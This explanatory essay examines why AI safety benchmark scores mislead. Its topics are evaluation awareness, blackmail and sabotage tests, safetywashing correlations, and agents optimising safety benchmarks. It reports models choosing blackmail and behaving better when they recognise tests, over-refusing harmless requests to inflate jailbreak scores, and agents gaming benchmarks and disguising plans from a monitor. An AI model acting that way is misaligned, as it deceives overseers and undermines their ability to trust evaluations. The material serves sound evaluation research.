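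This conflicts with Anthropic's results less than it might seem to. OpenAI used one set of stories about AIs choosing between two actions, whereas Anthropic's documents explained a whole character and the reasons behind its choices. OpenAI expects that other kinds of documents might work better. Both companies found that good examples reduced blackmail, but since OpenAI saw little benefit elsewhere, a lower blackmail rate is weak evidence that a model has improved in general.

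In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new simulated scenarios that would elicit misbehaviour and still found failures in recent models from several developers.

#### What no failures in 300 runs would mean

Suppose a model never misbehaves in 300 runs of a blackmail-style test. If the runs were independent samples of the situations that matter, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs.

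But if the 300 runs are small variations on three basic scenarios, the sample size for judging new scenarios is closer to three than to 300. Even if the model misbehaved in 63% of all such scenarios, a random choice of three would include none of those about 5% of the time. By the same standard as before, the tester can say only that the model probably misbehaves in fewer than 63% of scenarios. If the developer has also trained the model on imitations of those three, they no longer represent the rest, and the tester can't draw even that conclusion.

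Small changes to a scenario can affect how a model behaves. In one version of the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues write that the 0% score of Claude Opus 4.5 applies to their current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

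B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, and C is the context, including its users and whoever oversees it. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other has it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The second clinic's patients may be much safer, but a test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score.

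A tester can't fix this by adding a standard correction for good software. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to help users check the models' answers. One model's score rose to the top of the scale, while another's didn't improve. So nobody can tell from a model's perfect score how either clinic's system behaves without testing the system too.

### Scores that follow general ability

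A more capable model may do better on a safety test because of its general ability, just as it does better on a chemistry exam. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worried that developers could then present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, whether or not they meant to mislead. They measured how closely safety scores followed ability.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They put results from 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this single score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.

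Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With n models, and no ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety, two of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If the safety ranking were exactly the reverse, the correlation would be −1.

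For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety test with a correlation that high is about as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, and higher scores always mean safer.

| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
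|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday cases | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people or AI judges prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
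| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to ability. The most useful contrast for scoring ethics is that more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can tell what is right, but worse on the sycophancy test, which looks at what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure ability while tests of behaviour measure something else, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking each test. The refusal tests in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index are probably closer to the jailbreak tests than to ETHICS.

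#### How ability gets into a safety score

Calibration is a good example because the mathematics shows exactly what happens. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It splits into two parts:

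Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often its answers are right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error. The second part gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate, regardless of how well calibrated it is.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answers 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time but always assigns its answers 80% confidence. Its confidence is 15 points too low, and its Brier score is 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. Model B gets the better (lower) score despite its worse calibration because it is right more often.

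Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for language models' Brier scores and 0.20 for their calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two methods of calibrating the same model, since accuracy then stays about the same. Using it to rank different models is a problem because their accuracy can differ.

BBQ is a test of social bias in AI models. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell which person fits. The others contain enough information to answer, so they test reading as much as bias. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with models' capability. BBQ's creators included them mainly for contrast, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on them as evidence of safety.

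#### What the correlations leave open

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate closely with general ability, because some kinds of safety may improve as models become more capable. A model that knows more about medicine, for example, will presumably make fewer dangerous mistakes when giving medical advice. But the score then provides little information that a general ability test wouldn't, and it isn't evidence that the developer did anything specific to make the model safer. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation with ability.

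The study also compared different developers' models, and the companies with the most computing power may also have spent more on safety training. OpenAI's midtraining experiment largely avoids this problem because it included no safety training. Yet as training on reasoning tasks went on, all three copies' scores rose on six of the seven chat tests of alignment, the exception being blackmail. The multiple-choice scores did not show the same steady rise.

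It is hard to say how much of this was real improvement. Better reasoning might help a model identify plans that would hurt somebody, but it might also help the model write answers that satisfy a grader's checklist, as in the earlier example of moral reasoning that mentions the people affected without weighing their interests. OpenAI doesn't separate these two effects. Either way, the result supports Ren and colleagues' warning that a model can get better marks for alignment without any safety training.

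The correlations come from models that are now several generations old, and they can change. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that Haiku 4.5 gets 98.0% of BBQ's ambiguous questions right, compared with 88.8% for Haiku 3.5. On the questions with enough information to answer, it does worse than the older model, at 71.2% against 76.7%, perhaps because it too often avoids a definite answer when the information supports one. A correlation between a test's scores and ability in 2024 therefore does not guarantee that a newer model will do better on that test.

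Vishwarupe and colleagues later examined 11 benchmarks used to assess alignment, including TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. They found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by giving sources or pointing out what the model is unsure about. A model could therefore get the top score on all 11 without helping its users catch its mistakes.

#### What full marks in ethics would mean

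If a model answers every question in ETHICS correctly, that is good evidence that it can recognise what most people would consider right in everyday cases, but much weaker evidence that it will act accordingly. Kutasov and colleagues give an example from the blackmail test in which a model has the moral knowledge it needs, writing that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but argues for the plan anyway because the stakes are high.

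A high safety score is also not much of an achievement if it could be predicted from the model's ability. Suppose ability and safety scores have a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.82, and a new model is 2 standard deviations above average in ability. Its expected safety score is 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 standard deviations above average. If it scores 1.70, only the extra 0.06 could reflect better safety work, and a difference that small could easily be luck. A model of average ability that scored 1.00 would rank lower, but it would have exceeded its expected score by 1.00.

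Someone who wants fewer false answers can choose the model with the higher score, but a regulator or investor who wants to reward effort on safety should instead look at how much each model's score differs from its expected score.

### Recognising the test

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector is watching. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a model that identifies a scenario as fictional might respond to it as fiction.

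Researchers look for evaluation awareness in several ways. They can check whether the model mentions in its answer or visible reasoning that it may be in a test, which is called "verbalised" awareness. If they have a way to examine the model's internal activity, they can also look there for awareness that it doesn't verbalise. Or they can ask the model directly whether a conversation was a test. Its answer shows whether it can tell, but not whether the thought occurred to it, or affected its behaviour, before anyone asked.

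#### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it a task, such as preparing data to train a certain behaviour out of a model. A second model played the users and simulated the results of any tools the first one used.

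The researchers confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models they tested. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of these judged them all to be false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. Openly refusing isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show how the model would have done the work, so the lack of confirmed sabotage is less informative than it looks.

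The two models differed in how often they brought up the possibility of a test.

| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, early version | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures include cases where the model mentioned a test only as one possibility, and it often went on to do the task as if it were real. They therefore don't show that the behaviour in a third of Sonnet 4.5's conversations was fake. The true rate of awareness could also be higher than these figures. GPT-5's rate of zero isn't comparable with the others because the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

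The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it was no worse at recognising tests when asked, and in some settings it was 2 to 3 percentage points better. A developer who judged a test's realism by how often a model mentioned being tested might therefore think the test had become more realistic, when the newer model was only less likely to mention it.

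The rate also depends partly on how the tester counts attempts. The model running the test could go back to an earlier point and try again, which it often did after the tested model refused or became suspicious. Suppose the tested model mentions a test in the first attempt but not in the next two. The rate is 0% if only the last attempt counts, 100% if any attempt counts, and 33% if the attempts are averaged. Keeping only the last attempt also selects for conversations in which the model doesn't voice suspicion, though it may still be suspicious. Souly and colleagues consider this a minor problem with current models.

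They also checked whether the models could tell the simulated setting from real use. On ordinary programming tasks taken from the researchers' own work, the models could hardly tell the difference. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because they noticed how sensitive the task was.

This kind of suspicion does not necessarily make a test invalid. A model doing real sensitive safety research at an AI company might also suspect a test, in which case its simulated behaviour would still be a fair sample of its real behaviour. Few models do such work yet, so no one can compare the two.

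#### A suite of tests that Anthropic stopped trusting

When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it published results from its automated audit but not the full results of its blackmail-style tests. In the system card, its report on the model and its safety tests, Anthropic explains that about 9% of the 830 audit conversations contained clear verbal signs that the model was aware of being tested, and that this problem had "largely invalidated" the three scenarios in the blackmail suite.

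Anthropic explains in the card, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that Haiku 4.5 often mentioned the possibility of a test in all three scenarios. The suite consisted of many similar versions of these scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't mention it. Anthropic therefore no longer trusted the suite to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

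Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5, along with one other model, on imitations of these scenarios, so there would have been two reasons to doubt a low blackmail rate if one had been published. The reasons may be connected, because a model that has seen thousands of imitations may have learned to recognise the type of scenario as well as how to behave in it. Kutasov and colleagues don't test this. OpenAI raises the same possibility about midtraining, and recommends that future experiments check whether midtraining makes models better behaved or only more aware of tests.

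Anthropic still published the audit, in which Haiku 4.5 had the best safety results of any Anthropic model up to that time. In an earlier version of the audit, Haiku 4.5 showed more than seven times as much awareness of being tested as Claude Opus 4.1, and it still showed more than three times as much after Anthropic filtered out some of the less realistic scenarios. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this awareness was hiding an urgent problem, partly because the similar Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well in real use. But it wasn't confident enough in the scores to claim that Haiku 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4.5. This seems a reasonable way to use a compromised test, because the large improvement over Haiku 3.5 probably reflects safer behaviour, while a small lead over a similar model may not.

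#### Does awareness change behaviour?

The rates above don't show whether models behave better *because* they recognise a test. Anthropic tried to find out by weakening this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers compared its internal activity after prompts indicating a test and prompts indicating a real conversation. The difference gave them a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and they reduced the model's activity in that direction during its safety tests. As a control, they did the same with directions unrelated to testing.

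In the automated audit, one of the four directions tested had a clear effect. With that direction applied, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with users or developers who wanted something harmful. It then misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without such interference, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The audit may therefore have made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it would be in real use.

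Another possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model spots people with bad intentions. If it also suspects a test when a real criminal asks for help, it will refuse him too, and the original score was accurate. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because interfering with the suspicion would increase misbehaviour in both cases.

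Misbehaviour on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers weakened. But the model probably still recognised the tests, so the result doesn't show how it would behave if it suspected nothing. Using a tool that translates internal activity into words, Anthropic found that in the blackmail test the model was very often aware of being tested without saying so, and still fairly often after the intervention.

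The tool may also overestimate how often the model is aware of being tested. The researchers sampled 50 points in each conversation and counted the model as aware if the tool detected awareness at any of them. If the tool gave false alarms independently at 2% of points, it would flag 64% of conversations with an unaware model. The rate did fall when the researchers weakened the awareness direction, so the tool was evidently detecting something real, but the change in the rate is more reliable than the absolute figures.

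Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had better results on most measures of alignment, but also "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates this awareness. It also objects that many of the graders are Claude models themselves, so their agreement may come from shared assumptions. It argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

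#### What a clean record would mean if the model knew

The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the less a perfect score proves. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model always behaves well, and a 10% chance that it behaves well when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 20% of the other runs. The developer then does 50 runs and sees no misbehaviour. The table shows the chance, by Bayes' rule, that the model is the kind that misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

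| Share of runs that a bad model would recognise as tests | Chance that the model is bad after 50 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

A model that completes 50 test runs without misbehaviour gets the same published score whether or not it recognises the test. Those runs are almost conclusive evidence of good behaviour if the model never recognises the test, but they leave the developer exactly as uncertain as before if it always does.

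More runs help only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests. If it recognises all of them, even a million runs would leave the chance at 10%. If it recognises 99%, the developer would need about 500 clean runs to learn as much as from 50 runs at 90% recognition.

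## Designing scores that are harder to game

The designer of a score can rarely stop people from wanting to raise it, but can make it harder to game. In the credit-score example, one third of the rise in the score was real. If a better design halved borrowers' ability to game the score, half of the rise would be real, even though improving would be no easier.

### AI agents that optimise safety tests

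In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for training methods that make models safer. The agents optimized benchmark scores, so the researchers needed scores that were hard to game.

The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the score, and it could build on the other agents' results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, so the scores were under heavy optimisation pressure.

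Chen and colleagues used four safeguards:

- Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, hid harmful requests behind an added string of text, a role-play or a change of wording. A model that had learned to spot only one of these disguises would still fail the other tests. This guards against causal failure, in which training changes a sign of safety without changing the behaviour behind it.
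- A hidden held-out benchmark tested the same failure with different material. The agents' instructions didn't mention it, and the operating system kept its data out of their reach. A hidden test doesn't prevent gaming, but it can reveal it.
- A capability check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This limits the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which effort moves away from whatever the score leaves out.
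- A separate behavioural audit used another AI model to invent new situations and hold conversations of one, three or five turns with the trained model. A judge then scored the worst behaviour in each conversation.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model resisted 60% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method had achieved half of the possible improvement.

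For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the audit, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's imitation scenarios, by contrast, had improved results on the test but not in the audit.

The audit is stronger evidence than the hidden benchmark. For some failures, such as power-seeking, the hidden benchmark was only an unseen part of a benchmark used for scoring. The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, but they didn't use the audit results to choose anything.

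The capability check could detect only large drops in ability. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. None of these methods failed the check, because its tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Larger tests would detect smaller drops, but the researchers had to run the tests on every method and wanted each run to take only minutes.

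#### One benchmark instead of several

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by having one team of agents optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. The team's best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, the same method achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, where a negative score means it did worse than no training.

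A repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks used three larger teams, each optimising for a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own scores, but each team's winning method hardly changed the average result on three benchmarks the team had not optimised for.

The jailbreak teams also found that refusing more requests was an easy way to raise a score. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required at least 58%.

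These experiments covered only two of the ten failures, but they make a strong case against relying on one benchmark, because in both cases the gains mostly disappeared on other tests of the same failure. Several benchmarks take more time to build and run than one, and they help only if they differ from one another.

#### High scores beyond the point where they help

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. The table shows the average audit score, from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

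| Failure | Untrained model | Bottom method | Method at the 10th percentile | Middle method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and middle methods. For deception, the top method did no better in the audit than the middle one, and the bottom method did worse than no training, even though its benchmark score had risen slightly.

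This looks like the pattern Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule was meant to address, where a score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. But Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may have been close to their limit, or that the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. In either case, a designer could audit several good methods and choose among them for other reasons, such as how well the model still follows instructions.

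#### Cheating by the agents

A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 of them (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. The researchers excluded all 39. Only one had reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

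Resubmitting works because of regressional failure. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will average about 2.3 points too high. A designer can remove this advantage by averaging all the runs, or by testing the winner again and using only the new result.

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and another monitor had inspected each method's code before training. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs. Claude models served as researchers, monitors, auditors and judges, so they may have shared the same blind spots.

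The experiment was also limited to failures that researchers already know how to measure, and its benchmarks and audit are both proxies for behaviour in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. The capability check covered only three abilities, so the training could have damaged others.

### Combining several measures

When a score combines several measures, an arithmetic mean lets a high result on one make up for a low result on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root, allows much less compensation.

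| Three indicators | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two means also create different incentives. Suppose a company has indicators of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and can raise any one of them by 0.1. With an arithmetic mean, each choice adds 0.03 to its score, so the company will pick whichever is easiest. With a geometric mean, raising a strong indicator adds less than 0.02, while raising the weak one adds 0.11. The geometric mean therefore makes it harder to get a good score by working only on what is easy to improve.

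Chen and colleagues combined scores from their three benchmarks using a geometric mean. In one run on sycophancy, they allowed only a basic form of training on public data. The best method achieved 41% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 1.5% on another. Its geometric mean across all three was 6%, whereas an arithmetic mean would have been at least 14%.

#### When a zero should be fatal

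A zero on one indicator should reduce the whole score to zero only if nothing else can make up for what is missing. A financial adviser who steals from her clients isn't trustworthy, however punctual and polite she is. An adviser who never sends a newsletter may still be very trustworthy, so a zero for newsletters should lower her score only slightly, if at all.

A zero also has to reflect what the company or model actually does. If a company doesn't answer a question about whistleblowers, a rater might record the missing information as a zero. A short test can produce a zero by chance. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 7% chance of failing every question on a 25-question test.

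A geometric mean also needs a scale on which zero means the quality is absent. In the table, the company with indicators of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below the one with three indicators of 0.5. If the rater added 1 to every indicator, so that the scale ran from 1 to 2, the first company would get 1.58 and the second 1.50, and their order would reverse. Many surveys use scales from 1 to 5 with no such zero, so rankings based on geometric means of their results would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

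In the experiment on safety benchmarks, a score of zero meant no improvement over the untrained model. A zero is a sensible reason to reject a training method meant to fix a failure. But improvement would be an odd measure for comparing finished models, because a model that was already nearly perfect would have almost nothing left to improve.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they had agents work on ten failures at once, using the audit results as the score. The untrained models were already fairly safe in most areas, so a single area without improvement would often have made the score zero. They therefore took the geometric mean over the areas that improved and multiplied it by the share of areas that improved. A method that achieved 30% of the possible improvement in nine areas and none in the tenth would get 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 instead of zero. This rule could let a model get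 worse in one area, so they rejected any method that made any area significantly worse.

#### Minimum standards

A minimum standard is a simpler way to make one failure decisive. The subject must meet it before the rest of the score counts, but gets no extra credit for exceeding it. The capability check worked this way, and the runs on ten failures had a similar limit on refusing harmless requests.

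The limit on refusing harmless requests made a large difference. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest score was 48.0, but the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests.

Optimisation also tends to leave a subject barely meeting the minimum. The winning method in that run only just met it, and in a second run on a larger model the winner passed by 0.001 on a scale of 1 to 10. Thomas and Uminsky mention the same effect among the known ways of gaming Soviet production targets, where results clustered around the threshold. A designer who sets a minimum should expect most high scorers to be close to it, and should leave a margin for measurement error.

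The designer can also publish the measures without combining them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, recommends reporting a model's capability, its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately. A model's high capability then can't hide its bad behaviour. But buyers who want one ranking may average the numbers themselves, probably without considering how to treat a zero.

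Basing pay on several measures instead of one can make gaming harder. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses only on billable hours and switched to seven criteria, including integrity and quality of work. The example shows that a firm can make this change, but not that its lawyers behaved better afterwards.

### Giving a gameable score less weight

A decision-maker can reduce gaming by giving the score less weight. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is lower than the data would seem to justify.

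Consider a lender who wants to estimate each borrower's reliability, q, and sets the estimate at b times the borrower's score. The weight b now plays the part of the stakes in the earlier model, so a borrower with gaming ability g raises her score by bg. Her score is q + bg, and the lender's estimate is

b(q + bg) = bq + b²g

The estimate differs from her true reliability by b²g − (1 − b)q. If reliability and gaming ability vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared error is

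(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the cost of using too little of the information about reliability, and the second is the cost of gaming.

| Weight b | Average squared error | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Ignores the score |
| 0.59 | 0.289 | Commits to the best weight |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | Keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data |
| 1 | 1 | Takes the score at face value |

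A lender who takes the score at face value does no better than one who ignores it. One who notices the gaming might keep re-estimating the weight from new data. If the current weight is b, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + b²), so the adjustments can stop when the two are equal, at about 0.68. The lender then interprets the scores correctly, but the weight still encourages more gaming than necessary. Lowering it slightly barely affects how well the lender interprets the scores and makes them more informative. The error is smallest at 0.59, where it is about 9% lower than at 0.68.

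The lender has to commit to this weight in advance. Once borrowers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their data is 0.74, so the lender will be tempted to use that instead. If borrowers expect this, they will game the score more from the start. Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that relies less on credit scores than its rivals will lose money to them. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a competitive market may therefore need government intervention or an agreement among lenders to reach the lower weight.

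Underweighting may be more valuable for ethical qualities, because people who have less of them are probably more willing to game the score. If reliability and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.5, the same model gives an error of 0.53 when the lender keeps adjusting the weight and 0.43 with the best committed weight of about 0.56. The reduction in error rises from 9% to 19%.

Giving a measure less weight also reduces the incentive for real improvement, an effect the model leaves out. If a regulator halves the weight of infection rates in a hospital's score, the hospital might report them more honestly, but its staff might also wash their hands less.

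Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a related idea in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and offered them money if it classified them as, say, high earners. In earlier trials, the researchers had paid people to change particular habits and measured how much those habits changed. People found it easier to alter outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and easier to alter simple averages than complex patterns such as variation in the length of calls.

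The researchers then built a rule that gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake. When participants knew how the rule worked, an ordinary rule's predictions became 23% worse on average, while the adjusted rule's became about 8% worse. This evidence is useful because the participants were trying to earn real money. But the researchers could check the predictions against known facts about the participants, such as their income. Someone designing an ethics score usually has no such facts to train a rule on, and would also have to find out how hard each indicator of ethics is to fake.

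### Secret and published criteria

Keeping a scoring formula secret makes gaming harder because people don't know exactly what it rewards. But secrecy can also prevent improvement, because a company can't work on the parts of its safety record that a rater cares about if it doesn't know what they are. The company also can't contest a mistake in a formula it has never seen. The law may limit secrecy too. Björkegren and colleagues note that European data protection rules entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

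Many firms keep their rules secret and periodically update them as people learn to game them. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that this could work badly, because the rule and people's behaviour could take a long time to settle or never settle. Updating also relies on quick feedback, but a platform may take years to discover that someone has manipulated it.

The same argument has a long history in computer security. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. They agree that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack. But relying on secrecy as the main protection creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws that an attacker may find anyway.

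An encryption method can be public because its users keep the key secret. In a test, the closest equivalent to the key is probably the current set of questions. A test-maker can keep those questions private and still publish what the test measures, how it is scored, its known gaps and some sample questions. Chen and colleagues did roughly this when they told their agents which failure to fix and which benchmarks counted, but showed them no test questions.

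The analogy is imperfect because a good encryption key reveals nothing about other keys, while a few sample questions may reveal a lot about the rest. A developer could use those samples to generate thousands of similar questions, as Anthropic did with its imitation scenarios. Keeping questions private therefore protects well against memorised answers but not so well against training on the style of a test.

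To avoid immediately helping attackers, security researchers can tell a system's maker about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. Test-makers could use the same procedure when someone finds an easy way to raise a score. Hall and colleagues also describe bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A reward for showing how to game a benchmark would give some of the people best at gaming it a reason to explain their methods.

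### Changing the questions and rechecking the test

Even secret test questions become less reliable with repeated use. They can end up in a model's training data, and developers can learn from each published result which methods do well, so a hidden test can become a target if people consult it often enough. Chen and colleagues used their audit as an independent check in the main experiment, but as the optimisation target in the runs on ten failures. The audit scores from those runs measure how well the optimisation worked, so they are not held-out evidence.

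Replacing old questions with new ones limits memorisation. Ulurmak and Kurban mention LiveBench, which takes questions from recent sources to reduce the chance that a model has already seen them. They also cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models well. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. The small difference suggests that age is only part of the problem. A new benchmark of easy questions may be useless within months. Saturation doesn't prove that models gamed a benchmark, because they may have become good at the task.

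New questions make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose last year's model scored 80 on the old questions and this year's model scores 80 on the new ones. If last year's model gets only 70 on the new questions, they are harder, and the newer model is about 10 points better on them. The test-maker can check this only if the old model is still available. Reusing some old questions also helps, but makes them more likely to leak.

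New questions can still measure the wrong thing, so a test-maker also needs to repeat the validity checks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that bad results came from the failure they wanted to study rather than from misunderstanding the task. This takes a person a few hours at most, but it gives little evidence of how next year's models will respond.

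A test-maker who also has a held-out measure could recalculate the correlation between that measure and the target score after each round. A sharp drop may mean that the score has stopped working as a guide, or it may be harmless, as in the example of the hospital wards that all got enough staff. The test-maker should find out why the correlation dropped before publishing another ranking.

### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

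Making questions harder to game does little about risks that no question covers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks in predefined situations. Another 33 tested for new forms of risks that researchers already expected, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

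The benchmarks also had other features that make them easier to game or to misread:

- 89% used a fixed set of data, which a developer can learn over time.
- 68% tested only single exchanges, so they could miss a model that resists one harmful request but gives way after ten polite ones.
- 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which treat a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equal failures if both count as harmful.
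- Only 34% stated which risks they did not cover.

The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indications of a trend. A few doubtful cases wouldn't close the largest gaps.

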